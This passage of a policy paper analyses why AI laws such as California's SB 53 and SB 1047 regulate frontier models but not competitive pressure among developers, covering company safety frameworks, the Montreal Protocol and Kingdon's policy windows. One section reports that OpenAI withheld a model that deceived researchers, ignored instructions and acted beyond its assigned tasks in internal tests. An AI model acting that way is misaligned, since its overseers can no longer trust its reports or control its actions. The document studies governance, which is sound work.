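Reputation probably matters more than the fine. If detection also drives away customers, the company must add that loss to the fine. With the same gain and the same chance of detection, a loss of more than $39 million would make the violation unprofitable. That is about 0.4 percent of a year's revenue for the $10 billion company and nearly 8 percent for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. The prospect of a fairly small scandal could therefore deter a large company when the fine would not, unless its customers benefit from the carelessness and other people bear the harm.

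Courts could add to the cost through liability. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. A published framework would give the victims' lawyers evidence of what the company knew. SB 53 might therefore have more effect through private lawsuits than through its own fines.

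If a company finds its framework too expensive, SB 53 allows it to publish a weaker one and explain why. This is easier than violating the framework, so revisions are better evidence of competitive pressure than violations.

### When a few systems escape

Even perfect compliance by the companies under a rule may not be enough. Suppose 98 percent of AI systems follow the rule and 2 percent lie outside it, perhaps because their developers work abroad or train below the compute threshold. Each outsider leaves 1.2 successors and each insider 1.0. The ratio of outsiders to insiders starts at 1 to 49 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so outsiders exceed half of the population when:

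1.2^n > 49, or n > ln 49 / ln 1.2 ≈ 21.3

Weakly constrained agents that start at 2 percent pass half in the 22nd generation, when their share is 53 percent. In the earlier example, they started at 10 percent and needed 13 generations. A rule that brought four fifths of them under control at the start would thus delay their majority by only nine generations.

The 1.2 is an assumption, as before, and so is the idea that it never changes. Other pressures could change the result a great deal:

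| What changes | Outsiders' fitness | Generations until they exceed half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 22 |
| Liability halves their advantage | 1.1 | 41 |
| Buyers or import rules close 10% of the market to them | 1.08 | 51 |
| Buyers or import rules close 20% of the market to them | 0.96 | Never |
| 1% of insiders' successors leave the rule each generation | 1.2 | 15 |

The market figures are based on the assumption that outsiders' fitness falls in proportion to the customers they lose, so closing just over one sixth of the market to them cancels their advantage. This is a point in favor of the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed, because a few large importing countries could close that much of the market without the cooperation of the outsiders' governments.

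The last row shows the opposite danger. Brookings mentions critics who fear that companies will stay just under SB 53's compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid its revenue test. Better algorithms make it easier to stay under the compute threshold.

A model below the threshold is usually less capable than the leading ones, and buyers care about capability, so a developer outside the rules may save money on safety and still have a fitness below 1.0. Foreign developers with plenty of compute and companies that distill someone else's frontier model are more worrying.

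It also exaggerates the advantage of escaping a rule as light as California's. If paperwork is the only difference, outsiders might have a fitness of 1.01 and would need 392 generations to become the majority. But a rule this light also does little to make insiders careful, so selfish systems could spread among them instead.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

The companies' frameworks provide some direct evidence about competitive pressure. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen organizations with frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explicitly or implicitly measured their risks against competitors' models. The reasoning is that a dangerous model adds little danger if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one with weak safeguards.

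OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause on responding to competitors. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

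These conditions are better than none, but they tie OpenAI's minimum level of protection to that of its least careful competitor. If OpenAI were at eight on a hypothetical ten-point scale and a reckless rival were at two, OpenAI could drop to three and still be the more protective company.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could apply such a clause accurately. Developers struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, and they know less about their rivals' models and safeguards. A terrorist might not know which model has the weakest protections, or might combine two models with different strengths. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users who get it. The case for the clause is even weaker for loss of control, because two models that each carry an independent 1 percent risk carry a combined risk of almost 2 percent.

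Small increases in risk also add up. If companies make twenty changes that each raise total risk by 1 percent, the total rises by about 22 percent, even though each company could call its own change negligible. Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Google has changed how far its safety rules depend on what other developers do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of AI models a collective-action problem, and Google warned in that month's version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that warning in September. But under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google still considers whether similarly capable public models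 have few safeguards when it decides if the risk of misuse is acceptable. It does not consider this when judging safeguards for models that could automate AI research. That seems sensible, because comparison with a rival is least reassuring when the risk is loss of control.

A clause of this kind gives a company a permission it may never use, but transparency laws make it easier to use. A published framework helps buyers find a careful supplier and also helps a developer show that a rival has lower standards. The European Union could prohibit such comparisons, but Williams and colleagues find its AI Act ambiguous about them. The EU's code of practice appears to allow some comparisons for security measures.

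OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates for compliance with SB 53 and the European code, is more encouraging because it contains no clause about rivals' safeguards. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further safeguards. The law has therefore produced a commitment that does not depend on competitors. However, OpenAI still decides what counts as acceptable, and weakening its voluntary safeguards would not necessarily violate the legal framework.

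### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023 and implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. It weakened that commitment in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

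This is close to what Hendrycks predicted. A company publicly identified with caution concluded that it could not be much more cautious than its rivals. But the case is imperfect evidence for his prediction. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there had not yet arisen, so it changed its promise in anticipation of pressure. Any company that wants more freedom also has a reason to blame its competitors.

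Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the revision: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for any company to carry out alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

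Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously promised strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now promises less, but will do more if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and introduced regular public reports on overall risk. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

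The revised policy includes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that could automate or greatly speed up research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
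- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to do as well, though not necessarily delay.

Anthropic would rarely have enough evidence about every competitor to trigger its promise to match careful ones. A stricter law could help by making all competitors prove their safeguards to an independent examiner, which would supply the evidence and reduce what a company loses by delaying. Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. SB 53 does not supply that evidence, because it requires companies to describe their safeguards but not to prove them adequate.

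Companies have copied some precautions, though they have avoided others. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and some companies installed comparable filters to stop models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced such protections in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. Developers seem willing to follow a careful rival when the precaution is fairly cheap, but the competition clauses and the abandoned pause concern precautions that could weaken a company's competitive position.

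### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI provided a contrary case in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

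A $1 million fine cannot explain why OpenAI did not release the model, because it is trivial next to the sales from a major launch. Fear of a scandal, government pressure, or a sincere wish to avoid harm could each explain the decision better. SB 53 may still have had some influence, because it requires large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

The case also supports Cowen's point that people will not spread AIs that displease them. The agent deceived its developer and exceeded its instructions, which made it a poor product as well as a danger, and OpenAI removed it before customers could copy it. In the Price equation, this is the correction by developers that can outweigh selection. A harder test of Cowen's point would be a model that serves its buyers well and harms only other people.

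OpenAI also gave up little competitive advantage. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so it still had new products to sell. Mowshowitz reported the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that a leading company can accept a delay of weeks under intense competition, but not that it would accept a delay of a year.

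### Delegation, copying and speed

Even well-enforced model rules would leave much of the competitive pressure in the selection argument unchanged, because they do not limit how much work companies and armies hand over to AI. A manufacturer could let AI agents choose its suppliers, set its prices and dismiss its staff, and the developer of the underlying model would have the same duties as if the manufacturer had used it to correct spelling. The manufacturer's rivals could then feel obliged to do the same without any developer breaking a rule.

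The rules also do not determine which agents customers copy. In one of the simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, accuracy collapsed even though every agent ran on the same model. This kind of selection can happen among agents that all run on one carefully tested model. Rules for the developer can limit the agents' worst possible behavior, but customers choose among the behaviors that remain.

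Model rules also hardly affect the overall speed of development. A duty to test before release delays each model a little, but developers can work on the next one while they wait. If a rule halved the outsiders' advantage, they would need 41 generations instead of 22 to exceed half of the population. But if the time between generations also fell from a year to three months, they would pass that mark in about ten years instead of 22. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successor would address this directly, but no legislature has enacted such a wait.

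## Explanations for the gap between the argument and the law

A good explanation for the gap has to account for why legislators enacted some of what Hendrycks asked for but not the rest. Governments pay for safety research, four American states deny AI systems legal personhood, and a few laws reserve particular decisions for people. But neither the European Union nor any American state makes developers prove that a frontier model is safe before release, and his appeal to end competitive pressure has led to no law.

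Six explanations seem plausible. Bill texts, amendments, lobbying letters and advocates' statements show what people asked for and what they changed, but seldom show why. Few lawmakers have explained why they left competition out, so most of the causal claims below are inferences.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The remedies lacked the elements of a rule | Specific remedies became law more often than vague ones |
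| No single legislature could enact them | Domestic remedies passed and international ones stalled |
| The harm is gradual and has no identifiable wrongdoer | Laws cover sudden harm with a traceable cause and omit the rest |
| Restraint costs powerful interests more than disclosure does | Cheap remedies passed; expensive ones shrank or failed under lobbying |
| Advocates chose to push model rules | People who accepted the selection argument asked legislators for something else |
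| Legislators doubted the argument or never considered it | Legislative records contain objections to it, or nothing about it |

### Missing details

A remedy's specificity is a poor predictor of whether it passed. Aviation-style approval had all five elements of an enforceable rule but made no progress in the European Union or the American states, while research funding and the denial of rights had few of them and advanced quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a government needs no inspector or penalty to spend its own money or withhold rights it never granted. Remedies that restrain unwilling companies do need such elements, and the appeal to end competitive pressure had almost none. Missing details were probably enough to stop that appeal, but they cannot explain the veto of SB 1047 or the failure of the detailed treaty drafts.

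Vague proposals were also common in 2023. That year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, the AI company Imbue reviewed the more than 1,450 replies and concluded that many of the proposals were unlikely to work and rarely matched the harms they were supposed to prevent.

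Researchers on structural risk have since had time to make more specific proposals, and have partly succeeded. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Their proposals for restraint are much less developed. They would limit AI autonomy "in specific domains", but they do not say which domains, who would inspect them or what the penalty would be. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, and they concede that nobody has a compelling picture of how people could keep real influence in a society with very capable AI.

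One of their remedies, taxing AI revenue and distributing the money, could backfire. People would gain income but come to depend on a state that depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors. Most of their suggestions about these pressures are for research, such as simulating how competition changes a population of agents. Their governance proposals include IDs for AI agents, ways to undo an agent's actions, and records of which products depend on which models. They also mention the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. On restricting the development or use of systems of many agents, they write that "it remains to be seen what such restrictions should entail". They raise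 the possibility of a development standard that would caution against training agents in settings that reward deception, but this would not be binding.

By 2025, researchers had a better idea of what to measure but had not settled whom to restrain. A legislator could still turn one of the measurements into a modest rule, such as requiring any company with revenue above $500 million to report each year how much its AI agents spent without human approval. An auditor would check the figure, and the state would fine companies for false reports. This rule is no harder to draft than SB 53, so drafting difficulty does not fully explain why legislators concentrated on models.

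### What one legislature can do

California cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from racing to develop AI, and only an agreement among countries can restrain every laboratory. This is a good explanation for why Hendrycks's appeal to nations failed, but not for why approval before release did. A legislature could require every company that sells AI in its territory to get approval first, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 without waiting for other governments.

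The US government could also have removed one obstacle to cooperation between AI companies without needing a treaty. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* (2023), Anthropic told the NTIA that AI companies might violate antitrust law by working together on safety, and asked regulators to clarify what they would allow. Amodei was still describing much the same obstacle in 2026.

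Nor does coordination between nations have to be abstract. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They named eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, common in fire extinguishers. Each developed country had to hold its use of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993, and cut it to 50 percent from mid-1998. The treaty defined use by a formula:

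consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that made 80 units in 1986, imported 30 and exported 10 counted as consuming 100, so its limit would fall to 80 and then to 50. It could not comply by closing its factories and importing the same amount. The protocol also limited production and required members to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Members could vote to speed up the cuts without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 they had brought forward the end of CFC production in developed countries to 1996, apart from a few essential uses.

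The Montreal Protocol dealt with the kind of competitive pressure that worried Hendrycks. A chemical company that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, but a shared timetable removed most of that disadvantage. The companies still competed, but now to sell substitutes. The treaty changed which products competition favored, a smaller and more practical aim than ending competition.

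Domestic politics also helped. In 1986 the main American industry group accepted the idea of international limits, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American companies alone. A strict law in one large market can therefore create support for a treaty. State AI laws might have a similar effect if they became so expensive that companies wanted the same rules for foreign rivals.

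The treaty drafts on AI are modeled on the Montreal Protocol but cap compute instead of chemicals. The comparison fails partly because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, while a ton of a given CFC does no more damage from one year to the next. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes that cooled food just as well, but a government that wants the most capable AI for its army may see no acceptable substitute.

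Cheating is an even bigger problem. A country that secretly made 1 percent of the world's CFCs did roughly 1 percent of the damage, and scientists could find the evidence in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no trace in the air, and a single successful one might decide the race. The Montreal Protocol shows that rivals can agree on a specific limit and keep to it, but it is weak evidence that they would accept one on AI.

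### Harm without a culprit

The definitions in the model rules fit the idea that legislators prefer to regulate sudden harm with a traceable cause. California and New York count only catastrophes that arise from a single incident. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage and weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered similar harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime. That clause could apply to a selfish agent that sabotages a power grid, but not to thousands of obedient agents that leave people without work or influence.

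*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. In one pathway, companies adopt AI widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford basic necessities. Much of the response it suggests comes after a model's release and involves managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. That work falls mostly to labor and welfare agencies, which may be another reason a bill about AI developers would leave it out.

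Courts would also have trouble assigning liability. As Hammond and colleagues explain, liability often depends on somebody having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user should have expected the harm, perhaps nobody is liable. If several agents contributed, a court must also divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one responsible party, helps with this, but only after the court has found somebody responsible.

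Still, legislators regulate gradual harm that has no single culprit. Nobody could say whose spray can had damaged the ozone layer, but governments knew which chemicals to restrict and could count the tons. The difficulty with AI therefore seems more likely to be that the harm is both gradual and unmeasured. California's law on medical insurance supports this explanation, because each refusal of care concerns a particular patient and leaves a record.

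Legislators may have left out gradual harm because it is gradual, but this is an inference. The definitions would look the same if legislators had copied them from earlier proposals about dangerous models.

### The price of restraint

The burden on companies explains a good deal of which measures became law. A ban on AI personhood imposed no burden on any company, and SB 53 mostly required large developers to publish what they already claimed to do. Kulveit and colleagues predict a pattern of this kind when they warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

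SB 1047 is the best-documented case. The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 before a June hearing in the Assembly, according to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. In a coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website, opponents objected that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. They also warned that the bill would harm innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI.

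The bill then became weaker. In June it required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a dangerously risky model, but by August it required only "reasonable care". The June version would also have created a Frontier Model Division to receive the protocols and accredit auditors. The final bill dropped the division and had companies send their protocols to the attorney general. Fortune (2024) reported that the penalty for lying to the government changed from criminal to civil. Scott Wiener, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the latest amendments took many of the industry's concerns into account, so the link between lobbying and a weaker bill is documented in this case.

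Trade groups opposed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress publicly criticized it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, that the Democrats' arguments echoed industry talking points. This accusation comes from a supporter of the bill, and a legislator could worry about innovation without being directed by a company.

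Some evidence also comes from Europe. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to classify GPT-4 as a high-risk system, and that regulators had agreed. The EU later created separate duties for general-purpose models, so lobbying did not keep such models out of the law altogether.

Industry does not always win, however. California's insurance law makes insurers pay for doctors' time, and Illinois requires annual audits that California's lawmakers had dropped. A fairly demanding bill also won a large majority in at least one chamber, where the vote was 32 to 1.

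Lobbying can weaken a bill only after somebody has written it. It helps explain how requirements for approval and audits became requirements for disclosure, but not why so few legislators proposed measures aimed at competition itself. Perhaps they expected to lose, or perhaps the people who believed in the selection argument never asked them to propose such measures.

### What the Center for AI Safety asked for

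In an April 2023 newsletter, Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, compiled five policy proposals: a national AI regulator, clearer liability, controls built into AI chips, keeping AI out of nuclear command, and more money for safety research. In a separate item, it described how competition was changing the industry but offered no remedy. Anthropic had turned toward products, Elon Musk was preparing a new company, and Google was merging its two AI laboratories to move faster.

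According to the same newsletter, Hendrycks had joined more than 50 experts in urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act and hold developers liable for harm. He was therefore asking for rules on AI developers within weeks of publishing the selection argument.

In June the Center for AI Safety summarized that argument with the example of social media, where each generation of algorithms held users' attention better than the last and so became more addictive. It called for "proactive governance" but did not explain how the liability and human oversight it endorsed would weaken selection. In its one-page list of other people's proposals, it said it backed these measures because consensus with AI ethics researchers would make them easier to enact. It also promised in that document to release its own recommendations on the future effects of AI soon.

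The Center for AI Safety's reply to the NTIA, in which it supported licenses for frontier AI systems, is the clearest link between the selection argument and rules for AI models. The Center wrote in its newsletter that licensing could reduce the pressure on companies "to race ahead while cutting corners on safety". Before training a frontier model, a company might have to improve its security and plan for a gradual release. After training, it might have to demonstrate that the model was safe, as drug companies do with new drugs. Only a handful of systems would need a license, so the requirement probably wouldn't affect startups.

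This reason makes the gap look smaller, because the Center saw a rule about models as a way to deal with competition rather than a substitute for doing so. It thought a strict enough rule would make racing less attractive, much as requiring every developer to test removes the advantage of skipping tests.

The Center's lobbying affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later co-sponsored a less strict bill, SB 1047, with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The findings at the start of the final bill mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not competition among developers. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for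 responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

By 2025 the Action Fund was asking the federal government for quite different measures. It based its advice for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the strategy Hendrycks had just published with Schmidt and Wang. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, it urged the United States to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". It recommended export controls, chips that can report their location, cyber weapons to deter dangerous foreign projects, and faster domestic chip production. It also asked for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers, so it had not abandoned rules for AI models.

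The Action Fund gave national security as its reason. In *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, it warns that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, could leave American AI far behind. It also joined a coalition that wants to make American science ten times faster by 2030, as it announced in *Joining the ASAP Coalition*. These aims and the strategy behind them add to the competition that Hendrycks wanted to end, though the Action Fund still lists global cooperation on safety among its priorities.

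The Center and its affiliate therefore chose rules for AI models, and later national competitiveness, over a campaign to end competitive pressure. It is less clear that this choice caused the gap. Anderljung and colleagues were independently promoting rules for frontier models, and the Action Fund could not get even SB 1047 past the governor. The Center probably chose proposals it thought could pass, as its remark about consensus suggests, in which case the other obstacles partly caused its choices. None of these statements explains why the appeal to extinguish competition disappeared.

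### What legislators had in front of them

California's lawmakers had heard that AI competition could be dangerous. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reminded them that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. These 23 guidelines, which researchers had drawn up the year before, include avoiding an AI arms race and not cutting corners on safety. The committee also quoted the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which asks whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This question is close to Hendrycks's conclusion but leaves out the natural selection that he argues leads to it.

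The Assembly committee opened its own analysis with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that AI could even cause human extinction. Ignorance of the general problem is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, at least in California. Legislators knew that competition encourages carelessness and that AI might escape human control, and they responded with rules for individual developers.

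It is harder to establish whether legislators considered natural selection among AI systems. If they had considered and rejected the idea, there would probably be some record of their objections. The bill's findings contain none, but that could be because legislators doubted the argument, had never encountered it, or saw no need to mention it in a bill about dangerous models.

Legislators could have found good reasons to doubt the argument. Cowen, and later Boudry and Friederich, argued that competition might favor AI systems that people like. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But few legislators follow such debates, and the older scholarly criticism does not appear to have influenced the bills.

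### A solution ready at the right time

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a way to combine several of these explanations. Kingdon, a political scientist, based the book on 247 interviews about health and transportation policy in Washington. He observed that problems, solutions and political events, such as elections and changes in public mood, develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem because of a crisis or a new statistic, while specialists work on their favorite solutions whether or not anybody has asked for them. A major change becomes likely when problems, solutions and political events come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

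These windows tend to close quickly, so a finished proposal has an advantage over an unfinished one. Kingdon thought proposals survive if they are technically feasible, fit the values of the people who decide, and seem affordable. He compared the process to natural selection, with ideas floating in a "primeval soup" until some prevail.

In 2023, ChatGPT and the extinction statement drew attention to the problem and created an opportunity for new policy. In July, the White House invited the heads of seven AI companies to make voluntary commitments. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper that month, and Biden signed his executive order less than four months later. Officials could use the compute threshold at once because companies could calculate the number in advance and an existing law already let the president demand the information.

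The threshold was also easy to accept. In a January 2024 Lawfare article, Anderljung and colleagues expected their approach to affect only a handful of wealthy companies and place little or no burden on other developers. They worried that the rules might concentrate the market, so they recommended subsidies for smaller developers and stronger use of antitrust powers. These recommendations fitted Biden's policy of promoting competition far better than a call to eliminate competition did. Compute was a crude proxy for danger, but when a policy window opens, policymakers favor a solution that is available and good enough.

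Hendrycks had helped draw attention to the problem, but his main remedy for competition failed all three of Kingdon's tests. Nobody knew how to carry it out, it conflicted with antitrust policy, and it threatened the plans of every large developer. The dates and contents of the proposals are documented, but the explanation that the threshold prevailed because it was ready is an inference, although a fairly strong one.

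Kingdon's account is less helpful for 2025 and 2026, when legislators had more time and more proposals but still used the same threshold. By then, a state could also avoid conflicting rules by copying its neighbor's threshold. The account can also fit many outcomes after the fact, so it needs to be tested on future events.

Amodei's proposed wait between training a frontier model and using it to build the next one could provide that test. The proposal specifies who must wait, when the wait begins and roughly how many days it should last, and it would directly slow the race. If readiness matters most, Congress should be more likely to adopt it in the next window than it was to adopt Hendrycks's appeal. If cost matters more, lawmakers will shorten the wait or drop it, as they did with California's fines and audits.
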